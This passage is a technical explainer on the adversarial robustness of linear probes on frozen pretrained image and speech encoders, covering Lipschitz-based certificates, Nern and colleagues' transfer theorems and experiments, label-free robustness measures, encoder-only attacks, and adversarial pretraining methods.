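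The bound is useful in practice because m, the distance a representation can move without changing the label, can be much easier to compute than the robustness of the whole classifier. The preferred head stores one or more example vectors, called prototypes, for each class and chooses the class of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the predicted class is 3 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 7 away, the representation can move up to half the difference, which is 2, without changing the label. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant L is 5, the certified radius is 2/5 = 0.4. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the same approach for a head that models a pretrained encoder's representations as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and computes the radius from the encoder's local Lipschitz constant.

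### What the guarantee depends on

The row distance limits the change in score only if the head is linear. A head with a hidden layer may be very steep in places, so the calculation must use that head's own Lipschitz constant or safe distance. L must also account for any nonlinear step between the encoder and the probe, which is easy to overlook. For example, many systems rescale each representation to length 1, which can stretch small displacements by a factor of 1/r for a representation of length r.

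The norms must match as well. If L refers to ℓ2 changes in the image, the radius is an ℓ2 length. Someone who reads a radius of 0.5 as an ℓ∞ budget would believe the label safe when every pixel changes by up to 127 grey levels, but on a 224 × 224 image the radius only covers changes of about a third of a level per pixel.

In representation space, the rows must be measured in the dual of the norm used for the displacement, so that the inner-product inequality holds. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, but the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. Suppose each of 384 numbers in a representation moves by 0.1, and the difference between two rows has an ℓ2 length of 0.8 spread evenly over its entries. The ℓ1 length of that difference is about 15.7, so the gap can change by 1.57. Multiplying the ℓ2 length by the ℓ∞ displacement would give only 0.08.

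Suppose the whole classifier has Lipschitz constant L, with ℓ∞ as the norm for both pixels and scores. An attacker with budget ε may be able to lower the top score by Lε and raise another by Lε, so the gap between them must exceed 2Lε to guarantee that the label stays the same. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) prints this condition with Lε/2 instead, which is too weak. For example, a classifier that takes one number x and gives the scores x and −x has constant 1. At x = 0.4 its gap is 0.8, so the printed condition would allow any ε below 1.6, but the label changes once x drops below 0. The correct condition gives a radius of 0.4, which is exact. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no larger radius can be guaranteed in general from L and the gap alone.

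L also has to be valid over the whole ball of perturbations that the guarantee covers. Suppose an encoder's constant is 5 within a distance of 0.2 of the image, but 50 over any larger ball. The formula gives 0.5 for L = 5, but that L is valid only within 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko include this limit in their theorem by taking the smaller of the ball's radius and the formula's answer, then choosing the ball that makes the result largest. A global constant removes the limit and applies to every image, while a local one must be computed again for each new image, as Leino and colleagues point out.

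An estimate of L from random samples does not give a certificate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates the local constant from the gradients at random points near the image. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined a fragile network with an extra first step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The output is then constant except where the rounding jumps, so almost every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets a high CLEVER score. A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so he also considered replacing each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which random samples still almost never hit.

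Random noise also mostly misses the most sensitive direction of a trained encoder. If estimating L with random noise gave 5 and the true value were 130 times as large, in line with the lowest ratio that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, the certified radius in the example would be below 0.004. Khan and colleagues describe the robustness of their classifiers as empirical rather than certified, because their training penalises an encoder only for stretching distances to randomly sampled neighbours.

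A valid certificate proves only that the label is stable. If the probe classifies a dog as a cat with a wide margin, the formula still certifies the wrong label. Brau and colleagues therefore measure certified accuracy as the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at the chosen radius.

### Two theorems about frozen encoders

Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two results about a linear probe on a pretrained encoder. Their classification criterion is the derivation above without its last step. It compares the margin with the worst displacement D(x, ε) directly, so L doesn't appear. The prediction for x is robust to every perturbation within the budget ε if

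D(x, ε) ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

The budget can be measured in any norm. Since D(x, ε) is at most Lε, an image that passes the test with L also meets this criterion, but an image can meet the criterion and fail the test. For example, with a margin of 2.5, L = 50 and a budget of 0.5, the Lipschitz bound on the displacement is 25, so the test cannot certify the label. If the largest displacement is 2, the image meets the criterion and its label is safe. An image that fails the criterion may still be robust, because the largest displacement may not point towards a boundary.

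Their other theorem is about the loss, so it also covers tasks without classes. It bounds how much the average loss can rise under attack:

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C · ‖W‖ᵣ · S + B · √(ln(2/p) / (2n))

S is the adversarial sensitivity score, the average of D(x, ε) over n images. C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. For the usual classification loss, the weight factor ‖W‖ᵣ is the length of W's longest row. B is the largest value the loss can take. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − p.

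The proof first bounds the change in loss for one image. Displacing the image's representation changes each score by at most the length of the displacement times the length of the longest row of the weight matrix. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, minus the score of the correct class. If no score changes by more than t, neither term changes by more than t, so the loss changes by at most 2t and C = 2. Averaging over the images gives the first part of the bound. For losses where changes in the scores are measured with a different norm, the weight factor also changes. With the ℓ1 norm, for example, it is the sum of the row lengths.

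The remaining term allows for the difference between a sample and the population it comes from. If the loss never exceeds 10, then with 10,000 images and p = 0.05 the term is about 0.14. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. The images must be an independent sample that was not used to train the probe. For a fixed dataset the inequality holds without this term, and Nern and colleagues tested it in that form.

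Neither result depends on how the encoder was trained, because the proofs use only W and the encoder's outputs for x and x + δ. The inequalities hold whether the encoder learned from labels, learned from captions, or has random weights. Training matters only through its effect on the displacement and the margin.

Theories about what training produces can therefore reach other conclusions without contradicting these theorems. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a simple network on data generated from a small number of hidden features. It proves that an encoder can minimise the ordinary pretraining loss and still leave the downstream classifier fragile, while under further assumptions the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining carries over to that classifier. In the terms used here, ordinary pretraining permits large displacements of the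 representation.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same rise in loss but replaces the displacement with an adversarial contrastive loss. This loss is low when the representations of an image and its perturbed version point in nearly the same direction, compared with the representations of other images. The bound covers any head whose loss is Lipschitz in the representation, including nonlinear heads. Like the sensitivity score, the contrastive loss needs no labels, so the people who train an encoder can reduce it before they know the task.

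### Tests on two robust encoders

Nern and colleagues tested both results on two convolutional encoders from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One encoder, with about 46 million weights, had learned from CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in 100 classes. The other, with about 66 million, had learned from ImageNet. Their developers had trained both on adversarially perturbed images, so these tests show how far robustness carries over from encoders that already have it.

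They trained linear probes on three other datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They then ran two versions of PGD for 20 steps, one to raise the probe's loss and one to move the representation as far as possible. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. In the table, the scaled loss gap is the rise in loss divided by C and the weight factor, so by the theorem it can be no larger than the sensitivity score.

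| Encoder and probe data | Scaled loss gap | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
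| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The loss bound held in every case, usually by a wide margin. For the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 encoder, the longest row of W had length 4.4, so under the bound the loss could rise by at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. It rose by 0.74. A probe that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a limit of 8.6 guarantees nothing useful about accuracy.

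Every image that met the classification criterion also kept its label under PGD. But for the CIFAR-100 encoder, most of the images that kept their labels did not meet the criterion. On CIFAR-10, 13.4% of images met it, while 42.2% kept their labels. The exact shares are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 11.3% for the CIFAR-10 probe, 4.6% for Fashion-MNIST and 27.1% for Intel Image.

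The theorem does not depend on experimental support. Meeting its criterion in these tests does not prove robustness, because PGD may underestimate the worst displacement, but the perfect agreement is good evidence that PGD's estimates were close enough for this purpose.

Nern and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 encoder with budgets of 16/255 and 24/255, and its robust accuracy fell to 18.4% and 6.6%. They suggest that most images meeting the criterion at 8/255 are still robust at 16/255, since 18.4% is more than the share that met it. The totals make this plausible, but they don't show whether the images that stayed robust are the ones that met the criterion.

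In a regression experiment, Nern and colleagues compared three versions of a small network on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. One had random weights, one had learned to predict each shape's orientation, and one had learned the same task from adversarially perturbed images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, their sensitivity scores were 29.25, 23.80 and 2.29. Linear probes on each version predicted a shape's size, orientation and position. The largest scaled loss gaps were 2.43, 3.32 and 0.10, each below the corresponding score, so the bound held for all three encoders, as the theorem requires. With an ℓ2 budget of the same numerical size, the scores were 1.69, 3.15 and 0.15. Compared with random weights, ordinary training made the network less sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks but more sensitive to ℓ2 attacks.

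### Smaller weights and wider margins

The weight factor in the loss bound suggests that penalising large weights during training should make the probe more robust. Nern and colleagues tried this with a standard penalty on the squared weights. For the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 encoder, the longest row of the weight matrix shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. For Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder, the rise fell from 9.4 to 7.3. For Intel Image on the same encoder, it stayed at 0.14. The sensitivity scores did not change, because the encoders were frozen.

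This is weak evidence that the penalty makes labels harder to change. Halving every weight and constant halves all the scores, which usually reduces the rise in loss under attack but leaves every decision boundary in place. The classification criterion also gives the same result, because the gap and the row distance shrink by the same factor. Nern and colleagues did not report robust accuracy for the penalised probes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from boundaries moving rather than scores shrinking.

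Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, enlarged the margin itself. They tested three speech encoders on four tasks, including recognising keywords and identifying speakers. They first trained each encoder to keep its representations stable under attack, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on a weighted average of its layers. The attacker could add a signal whose ℓ2 norm was up to about 3% of the recording's. In a final step, they retrained only the classifier, using clean recordings and a loss that rewards distance from the nearest boundary. Averaged over the 12 pairs of encoder and task, this raised robust accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1. Since the encoders stayed frozen, the gain came from the classifier's boundaries.

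The same experiments show that a small displacement is not enough to make a probe robust. Stability training on one encoder, Wav2Vec2 Large, reduced the average worst displacement by 81.8% and raised robust accuracy by 43.8 points. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the loss term that keeps clean representations close to their original values, displacement fell by 93.2%, but robust accuracy rose by only 13.5 points and clean accuracy dropped by 20.8 points. An encoder can reduce displacement by making all its representations more alike, which also brings them closer to the probe's boundaries.

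### The sensitivity score on new data

The sensitivity score can be computed without labels and before training a probe. Nern and colleagues propose comparing the score on the encoder's pretraining data with the score on images from the new task. If the score is much higher on the new images, robustness probably won't carry over to a linear probe.

The CIFAR-100 encoder scored 1.0 on its own data and between 0.98 and 2.11 on the three new datasets. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. On those last two datasets, the probe's loss under attack was about 20 and 27 times its clean loss. The probes had 92% and 87% clean accuracy, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this weakness. Scores for the two encoders are not directly comparable, because the budgets differed and each encoder has its own scale.

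Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to the difference between ImageNet photographs and small images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. To test the effect of resizing, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images less.

| Size of the enlarged image | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

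Shrinking the images from 256 to 128 pixels lowered the score by only a fifth but more than tripled robust accuracy. The score is therefore a rough warning and can't predict robust accuracy on its own. The falling score also doesn't show that the encoder is smoother on smaller images. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 at 256 × 256 pixels, but only 0.43 at 64 × 64. Dividing the score by these lengths gives 9 at 256 × 256 and 19 at 64 × 64.

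Nern and colleagues also ran a gentler test, using corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-100 encoder. As they added more random noise, the score rose from 0.835 to 0.949 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 40.9%. As they increased zoom blur, the score reached 1.195 and robust accuracy fell to 35.5%. Clean accuracy fell by less than four points in both cases, so most of the loss was in robustness.

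Robustness on ImageNet may be a good guide to robustness on other datasets when the encoders and images are more ordinary. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that, across self-supervised encoders, vulnerability on ImageNet correlates strongly with the vulnerability of linear probes on other datasets. Under attack, the encoder MoCo v3 lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% on the other datasets. This correlation helps in choosing between encoders, but a chosen encoder could still be far more sensitive on a particular dataset, as the ImageNet encoder was on Fashion-MNIST.

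### Probing compared with fine-tuning

The theorems still apply after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the encoder, so its sensitivity score has to be recomputed. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and a combination in which they trained the probe first and then fine-tuned all the weights. The table gives robust accuracy, with the sensitivity score after training in brackets.

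| Encoder and new data | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100, Intel Image | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
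| ImageNet, Intel Image | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

Fine-tuning always improved clean accuracy, for example from 70.9% to 94.2% for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10. But it also raised that encoder's sensitivity score at least threefold and destroyed much of its robustness. It made the ImageNet encoder more robust on the two datasets where the score had been very high, and made almost no difference on Intel Image. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before training may indicate that the encoder needs fine-tuning. This rule is tentative because it rests on two encoders and six encoder-dataset pairs, and the attack on the ImageNet encoder had only an eighth of the ℓ∞ budget used against the CIFAR-100 encoder.

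## When a large Lipschitz constant does and does not harm a probe

A wide margin and a small Lipschitz constant L for the encoder together guarantee that a probe is robust. But an encoder with a very large L can still support a robust probe, and a small L doesn't ensure that an encoder is useful. Probes on ordinary pretrained encoders do fail under attack, so L alone can't explain when an encoder's sensitivity does harm.

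### Rescaling the representation

Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing W by 10 makes L ten times larger. The scores W g(x) stay the same for every input, so no prediction changes and an attacker gains nothing. The margin also grows tenfold, because the representations and the boundaries are now ten times further from the origin. If the margin was 2.5 and L was 5, the certified radius was 2.5/5 = 0.5. After the rescaling it is 25/50, which is still 0.5.

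The sensitivity score also grows tenfold, so neither number can be used to rank encoders that have different scales. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, note that if a definition of robustness depends on scale, dividing an encoder's output by a large constant "improves" its robustness. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) avoids this by considering only features whose variance across the data is one, which also excludes features that have the same value for every image.

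Rescaling the representation can still matter when a new probe is trained with a penalty on squared weights. If the representation is made ten times larger, the probe can produce the same scores with weights a tenth as large, which makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. Training may then produce different boundaries, but this difference comes from the penalty and would disappear if the penalty's coefficient were made a hundred times larger.

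### Directions the probe ignores

Consider an encoder with two inputs and two outputs:

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, sin 1000x₂)

Suppose an encoder maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, sin(1000x₂)). Its Lipschitz constant L is 1,000, and changing x₂ by about 0.003 can take the second output from −1 to 1. A probe whose scores for two classes are x₁ and −x₁ gives that output no weight. At x₁ = 0.5, the representation is 0.5 from the boundary, and an attacker has to change x₁ by 0.5 to change the label. The certified radius from L is 0.5/1000 = 0.0005, which is a thousand times too small. Nern and colleagues' classification criterion, which uses the actual displacement of the representation, is also much too strict, because changing x₂ from 0 to 0.0006 moves the representation by more than 0.5 without changing the label.

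An exact test counts only movement towards a boundary. For the predicted class y and a rival class j, let uⱼ be the unit vector in the direction of w_y − w_j, and let mⱼ be the distance from g(x) to the boundary between the two classes. Apart from ties, the label survives every perturbation within the budget ε exactly when

max over δ of uⱼ · (g(x) − g(x + δ)) < mⱼ for every rival class j

The left-hand side is the furthest an attacker can push the representation towards that boundary. A test based on stretch uses Lⱼ, the local Lipschitz constant of the single number uⱼ · g over inputs within ε of x. The label is safe whenever ε · Lⱼ/mⱼ is below 1 for every rival. Rescaling the representation does not change the stretch-to-margin ratio, Lⱼ/mⱼ, because it multiplies both Lⱼ and mⱼ by the same factor. In the example with the sine, Lⱼ is 1 and mⱼ is 0.5, so the test correctly certifies every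 budget below 0.5.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a related idea in training, penalising a network's Lipschitz constant only along vulnerable directions. The paper still uses global Lipschitz constants and lists this as a limitation, since global constants can be conservative.

A representation with hundreds of dimensions can move a long way while moving only slightly toward a decision boundary. In 384 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically has a component along any given direction of about 1/√384, or a twentieth, of its length, so it would have to be around 20 times as long as the margin to cross a particular boundary. This may partly explain why Nern and colleagues' criterion missed most of the images that kept their labels under PGD.

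### Steepness far from the data

An encoder can also have a large Lipschitz constant only because it is steep at inputs that nobody will submit. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a network can classify every perturbed image correctly and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. A function that equals the class number on each ball is then continuous on the union of the balls, and a network can approximate it to within 0.1. Rounding the network's output to the nearest class number gives the right label for every perturbed image. A linear probe can do this rounding by giving each class number c the score c·z − c²/2, which is highest for the c nearest to the output z.

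Liang and Huang then add a steep region far from any valid image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They require an output near −1.1 when every input number is between 2 and 3, and near 0.1 when every number is between u and 4, where u is slightly above 3. As u approaches 3, the output has to rise by at least 1 over an ever shorter distance, so L grows without limit.

This example does not defend trained encoders, because Szymkowiak and colleagues found that theirs were sensitive to small changes in ordinary photographs, and more sensitive at images a few grey levels away from those photographs.

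The Lipschitz constants of individual layers are an even worse guide to robustness than L. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 1,000 and its second by 0, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1,000. Both layers have a constant of 1,000, but the output is always zero, so L = 0. Liang and Huang also used three methods to reduce the layer constants of four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. An unmodified ResNet-18 had 37.0% robust accuracy. The modified versions that kept clean accuracy above 92% had between 20.0% and 43.2%, and strong reductions often made them less robust. Networks trained on adversarial images had layer constants at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

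These experiments are weaker evidence about L itself, because the methods may have left the whole network's Lipschitz constant largely unchanged. The networks also contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature, and their scaling sometimes increased as that of the other layers decreased.

### Why a small constant is not enough

An encoder that gives the same vector for every image has L = 0. Every probe on it is perfectly robust but useless, because it assigns all images to the same class.

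There is a general limit on how far smoothness can help. Let a and b be images of different classes that a probe labels correctly. Their representations are at most L‖a − b‖₂ apart, and the straight line between them has to leave one class's region before it enters the other's. The two margins therefore add up to at most L‖a − b‖₂, and

smaller margin / L ≤ ‖a − b‖₂ / 2

Lowering the Lipschitz constant L reduces the largest possible margins in the same proportion. However smooth the encoder is, the formula can't certify both images at radii greater than half the distance between them.

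*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that a function can reach this ceiling. If images of two classes are at least c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c gives the right label under every perturbation smaller than c/2. So a smooth function can in principle be accurate, at least when the classes are well separated. The paper argues that the obstacle is training. With the methods available in 2018, guarantees were about the same on training images as on new ones, and larger networks and longer training hardly improved them. This suggests that the networks had failed to fit even the training images robustly.

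Liang and Huang worry that limiting L makes networks less able to represent the functions they need to. For example, no function with a constant of 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the steepness reaches 4. This is a problem for regression, but a classifier only needs to put each image on the right side of a boundary, and it can multiply a small difference in the representation by a large weight.

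### Probes use brittle directions

A probe can be robust on a sensitive encoder if it puts no weight on the sensitive directions. But ordinary training puts weight on any direction that helps to predict the label, and the loss on clean images does not depend on how far an attacker could move the representation. Suppose the second output of the encoder with the sine also helps to predict the label, and training produces a probe whose two scores are x₁ + sin 1000x₂ and its negative. If x₁ = 0.5 and the sine is 1, the first score is 1.5. Changing x₂ by 0.003 turns the sine into about −1 and the first score into about −0.5, so the predicted label changes. The encoder is the same as before, but its large Lipschitz constant now does harm because the probe uses the sine. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that images contain predictive but brittle features, training will often produce probes that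 put weight on such directions.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a better choice of directions can help. They trained a small encoder with 64 outputs on CIFAR-10 without labels, then froze it and trained linear probes on it. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 0.15%. Training the probe on adversarial images let it avoid some of the brittle directions, which raised its robust accuracy to 10.3% but cut its clean accuracy by about half, to 22.8%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the ordinary encoder's features, since the same kind of probe had 43.6% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy on another encoder that they had trained to retain information under attack.

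An attacker who can move representations far enough can succeed even in a random direction. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move a representation any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace. With a two-class linear probe, a random line always crosses the boundary unless the two are parallel, which has probability zero. The probe that ignores the sine is safe because its boundary is parallel to the sine direction. The paper also proves that any classifier, linear or not, that must label every input will fail with significant probability on at least one class, however well separated the classes are.

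A classifier that is allowed to abstain can resist this attacker if the classes are well separated. It predicts the label of the nearest training representation and abstains if that representation is too far away. The theorem describes an extreme case, since real encoders don't let an attacker move a representation without limit, but it explains why a linear probe can't rely on the attacker pushing in a harmless direction.

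### Limits on every downstream classifier

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any classifier, linear or not, built on a given encoder. Adversarial risk is the probability that some perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong label. Their bound uses the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z.

Let X be a random image and X′ the image after an attacker has moved it by at most ε. The representation vulnerability of g is the largest amount of information the attacker can destroy:

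RV(g) = max over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ]

For K classes, the theorem states that every downstream classifier has

adversarial risk ≥ 1 − ( I(X; g(X)) − RV(g) + log 2 ) / log K

The bound assumes only one thing about the data, that all classes are equally common. It holds for any measure of distance used in the budget and however the encoder was trained. It follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess one of K equally likely labels from a given amount of information. The difference I(X; g(X)) − RV(g) is the information that the representation still holds about the attacked image under the worst attack, and the representation can't hold more information than this about the label.

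With ten classes and no remaining information, the risk is at least 0.70, so robust accuracy can't exceed 30%. Zhu and colleagues estimated the remaining information in the final scores of several CIFAR-10 classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, both the estimated information and the actual robust accuracy were close to zero. For classifiers trained on adversarial images, the estimates implied upper limits on robust accuracy of around 75%, while actual robust accuracy was around 50%.

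These computed limits are less certain than the theorem. An encoder always gives the same output for the same image, so if 10,000 equally likely images all have different representations, the mutual information is log 10,000, or 9.2. That is more than log 10, which is 2.3, so the theorem permits a risk of zero. It becomes restrictive only if the attacker can make the representations of many different images identical. Zhu and colleagues estimated the information with a neural network and got at most 1.75 even without an attack, probably because the network could extract only part of it. Underestimating the information makes the limit on accuracy look stricter than it is.

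The theorem also doesn't imply that a large L is harmful. Multiplying a representation by 10 makes L ten times larger but leaves the representation's mutual information with the image unchanged. The same is true of any other reversible change, however much it increases L.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, study when an attacker can give two images of different classes the same representation. No classifier on that encoder can then label both attacked images correctly. For each pair, they look for the smallest budget that lets the attacker do this. Without an encoder, the attacker has to move both images to a common point, so the budget is half the distance between them. An encoder that discards information can lower it. For the inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5), half the distance is about 6.0, but if the encoder applies a ReLU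 to each number, a budget of 5 is enough. The attacker moves the inputs to (4, 0) and (4, −5), and the ReLU turns both into (4, 0). An encoder that never gives two inputs the same representation does not lower the budget, no matter how much it stretches distances.

Bhagoji and colleagues studied small networks trained to separate two classes of digits or clothing. They found that ReLUs and layers with fewer outputs than inputs raised the lowest loss any classifier could achieve under attack, and that this minimum loss was higher for narrower networks. Their method can't handle attention, so they give no figures for vision transformers.

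Both theories allow the downstream classifier to be as complex as necessary. A linear probe can fail much sooner, even when the representation still contains enough information for a more complex classifier to find the right label.

### Attacks that need only the encoder

*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) tests an attacker who has the encoder but knows nothing about the classifier. The attacker chooses a target image from another class and uses PGD to bring the perturbed image's representation as close as possible to the target's. If the remaining distance is smaller than the target's margin, the classifier gives both images the same label, whatever its weights are.

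Keeping the probe secret gave little protection in a test on MoCo v2, a ResNet-50 encoder trained by contrastive learning, with photographs of cats and dogs. A linear probe accepted 34% of the disguised images after 3 steps of PGD, 63% after 10 and 76% after 50.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also proposed ways to measure an encoder's robustness without labels or a probe. Each compares distances within the same representation space, so rescaling has no effect:

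- The displacement quantile is the share of random pairs of clean images that lie closer together than an image and its attacked version.
- The distance left is how far an attacked image remains from its target, as a share of the original distance.
- Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original.
- Overlap risk concerns two images that the attacker steers towards each other. It is the probability that the second image, once attacked, is closer to the first image's original than the attacked first image is.

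The table gives results for five encoders on photographs without people. All use ResNet-50 or a design based on it, and all but the first were trained without labels. The ℓ∞ budget in the first three rows was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

| Measure | Supervised | PixPro | AMDIM | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement quantile, 5 steps | 98.7% | 14.4% | 81.3% | 43.7% | 65.1% |
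| Displacement quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Distance left, 50 steps | 27.4% | 37.6% | 44.3% | 36.4% | 20.5% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.12% | 0.19% | 0.41% | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| Overlap risk | 92.5% | 39.7% | 34.3% | 45.6% | 91.8% |

The differences after 5 attack steps disappear after 50, so a weak attack can make an encoder look much smoother than it is. No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM was the hardest to steer towards a target but had the highest breakaway risk.

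Breakaway risk can be low even when the displacement quantile is high. After 50 steps, an attacked image's representation was further from its original's than 99.9% of clean pairs are from each other, yet it was almost never closer to a random other image's than to its original's. This can happen if the attack pushes the representation far from those of all clean images. A classifier that abstains on unusual representations might catch such an attack, but it would have more trouble with one that steers towards a real image's representation.

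Label-free measures can't show which directions a future probe will use, which limits how well they predict its robustness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska briefly trained MoCo v2 further on attacked images, producing three versions. Overlap risk fell from 91.8% to zero, and the distance left after 50 steps rose from 20.5% to between 63% and 72%. After this training, a 3-step attack on the cat-and-dog probe succeeded about half as often, but a 50-step attack still succeeded 72% to 76% of the time. The measures and the probe used different photographs, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But an attacker only needs to cross the probe's boundary, which may take much less movement than reaching the target's representation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that the successful attacks on the retrained encoders distorted the images in ways a person could notice.

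Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, compared attacks on frozen encoders in detectors of AI-generated images. The attacker knew the encoder but not the classifier on top, and could change each image by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. Making the raw representation as dissimilar as possible from the original fooled the detector on 50% of images with CLIP, 51% with Swin (another vision transformer) and 28% with DINOv2. When the attacker first trained a linear layer on real and generated images and then attacked that layer's output, the success rates rose to 83%, 84% and 49%. Moving the representation in directions that separate the classes was thus more effective than moving it as far as possible.

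## Training encoders on worst-case perturbations

The PGD attack that moves a representation as far as possible, without using the probe, can also serve as a training method. At each step, researchers run the search on the current encoder, then adjust its weights so that the perturbed image maps closer to a target vector r(x). In general form, they minimise

average over x of [ max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − r(x)‖₂² ] + a term that keeps the representation informative

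For an encoder trained from scratch, the target is usually its clean output, g(x), so the maximum is the square of the worst displacement D(x, ε). For an encoder already in use, the target can be the output of an unmodified copy. Neither case requires labels, so the search can run before anyone has chosen a task.

Without the extra term, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same vector. A VAE prevents this because its decoder must reconstruct each image from the representation, and contrastive learning does so by pushing the vectors of different images apart. No extra term is needed when the target is an unmodified copy of the encoder, because the copy already gives different images different vectors. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) adds the worst-case term to a VAE's usual loss as a separate penalty, and measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler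 divergence between the encoder's two output distributions.

If the target is g(x), the search can't start at the clean image. The squared distance is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. Starting from a random point nearby solves the problem.

### The Smooth Encoder

Cemgil and colleagues designed the Smooth Encoder to constrain a VAE's encoder between the training images, where the usual objective leaves it free. For each image, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean vector μ and a vector of standard deviations s. One training step runs as follows:

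1. Encode a training image x to get μ and s.
2. Run PGD to find an image x′ within a radius ε of x whose distribution is as far as possible from that of x, and encode it to get μ′ and s′.
3. Draw a representation z from the distribution for x, decode it and measure the reconstruction error against x.
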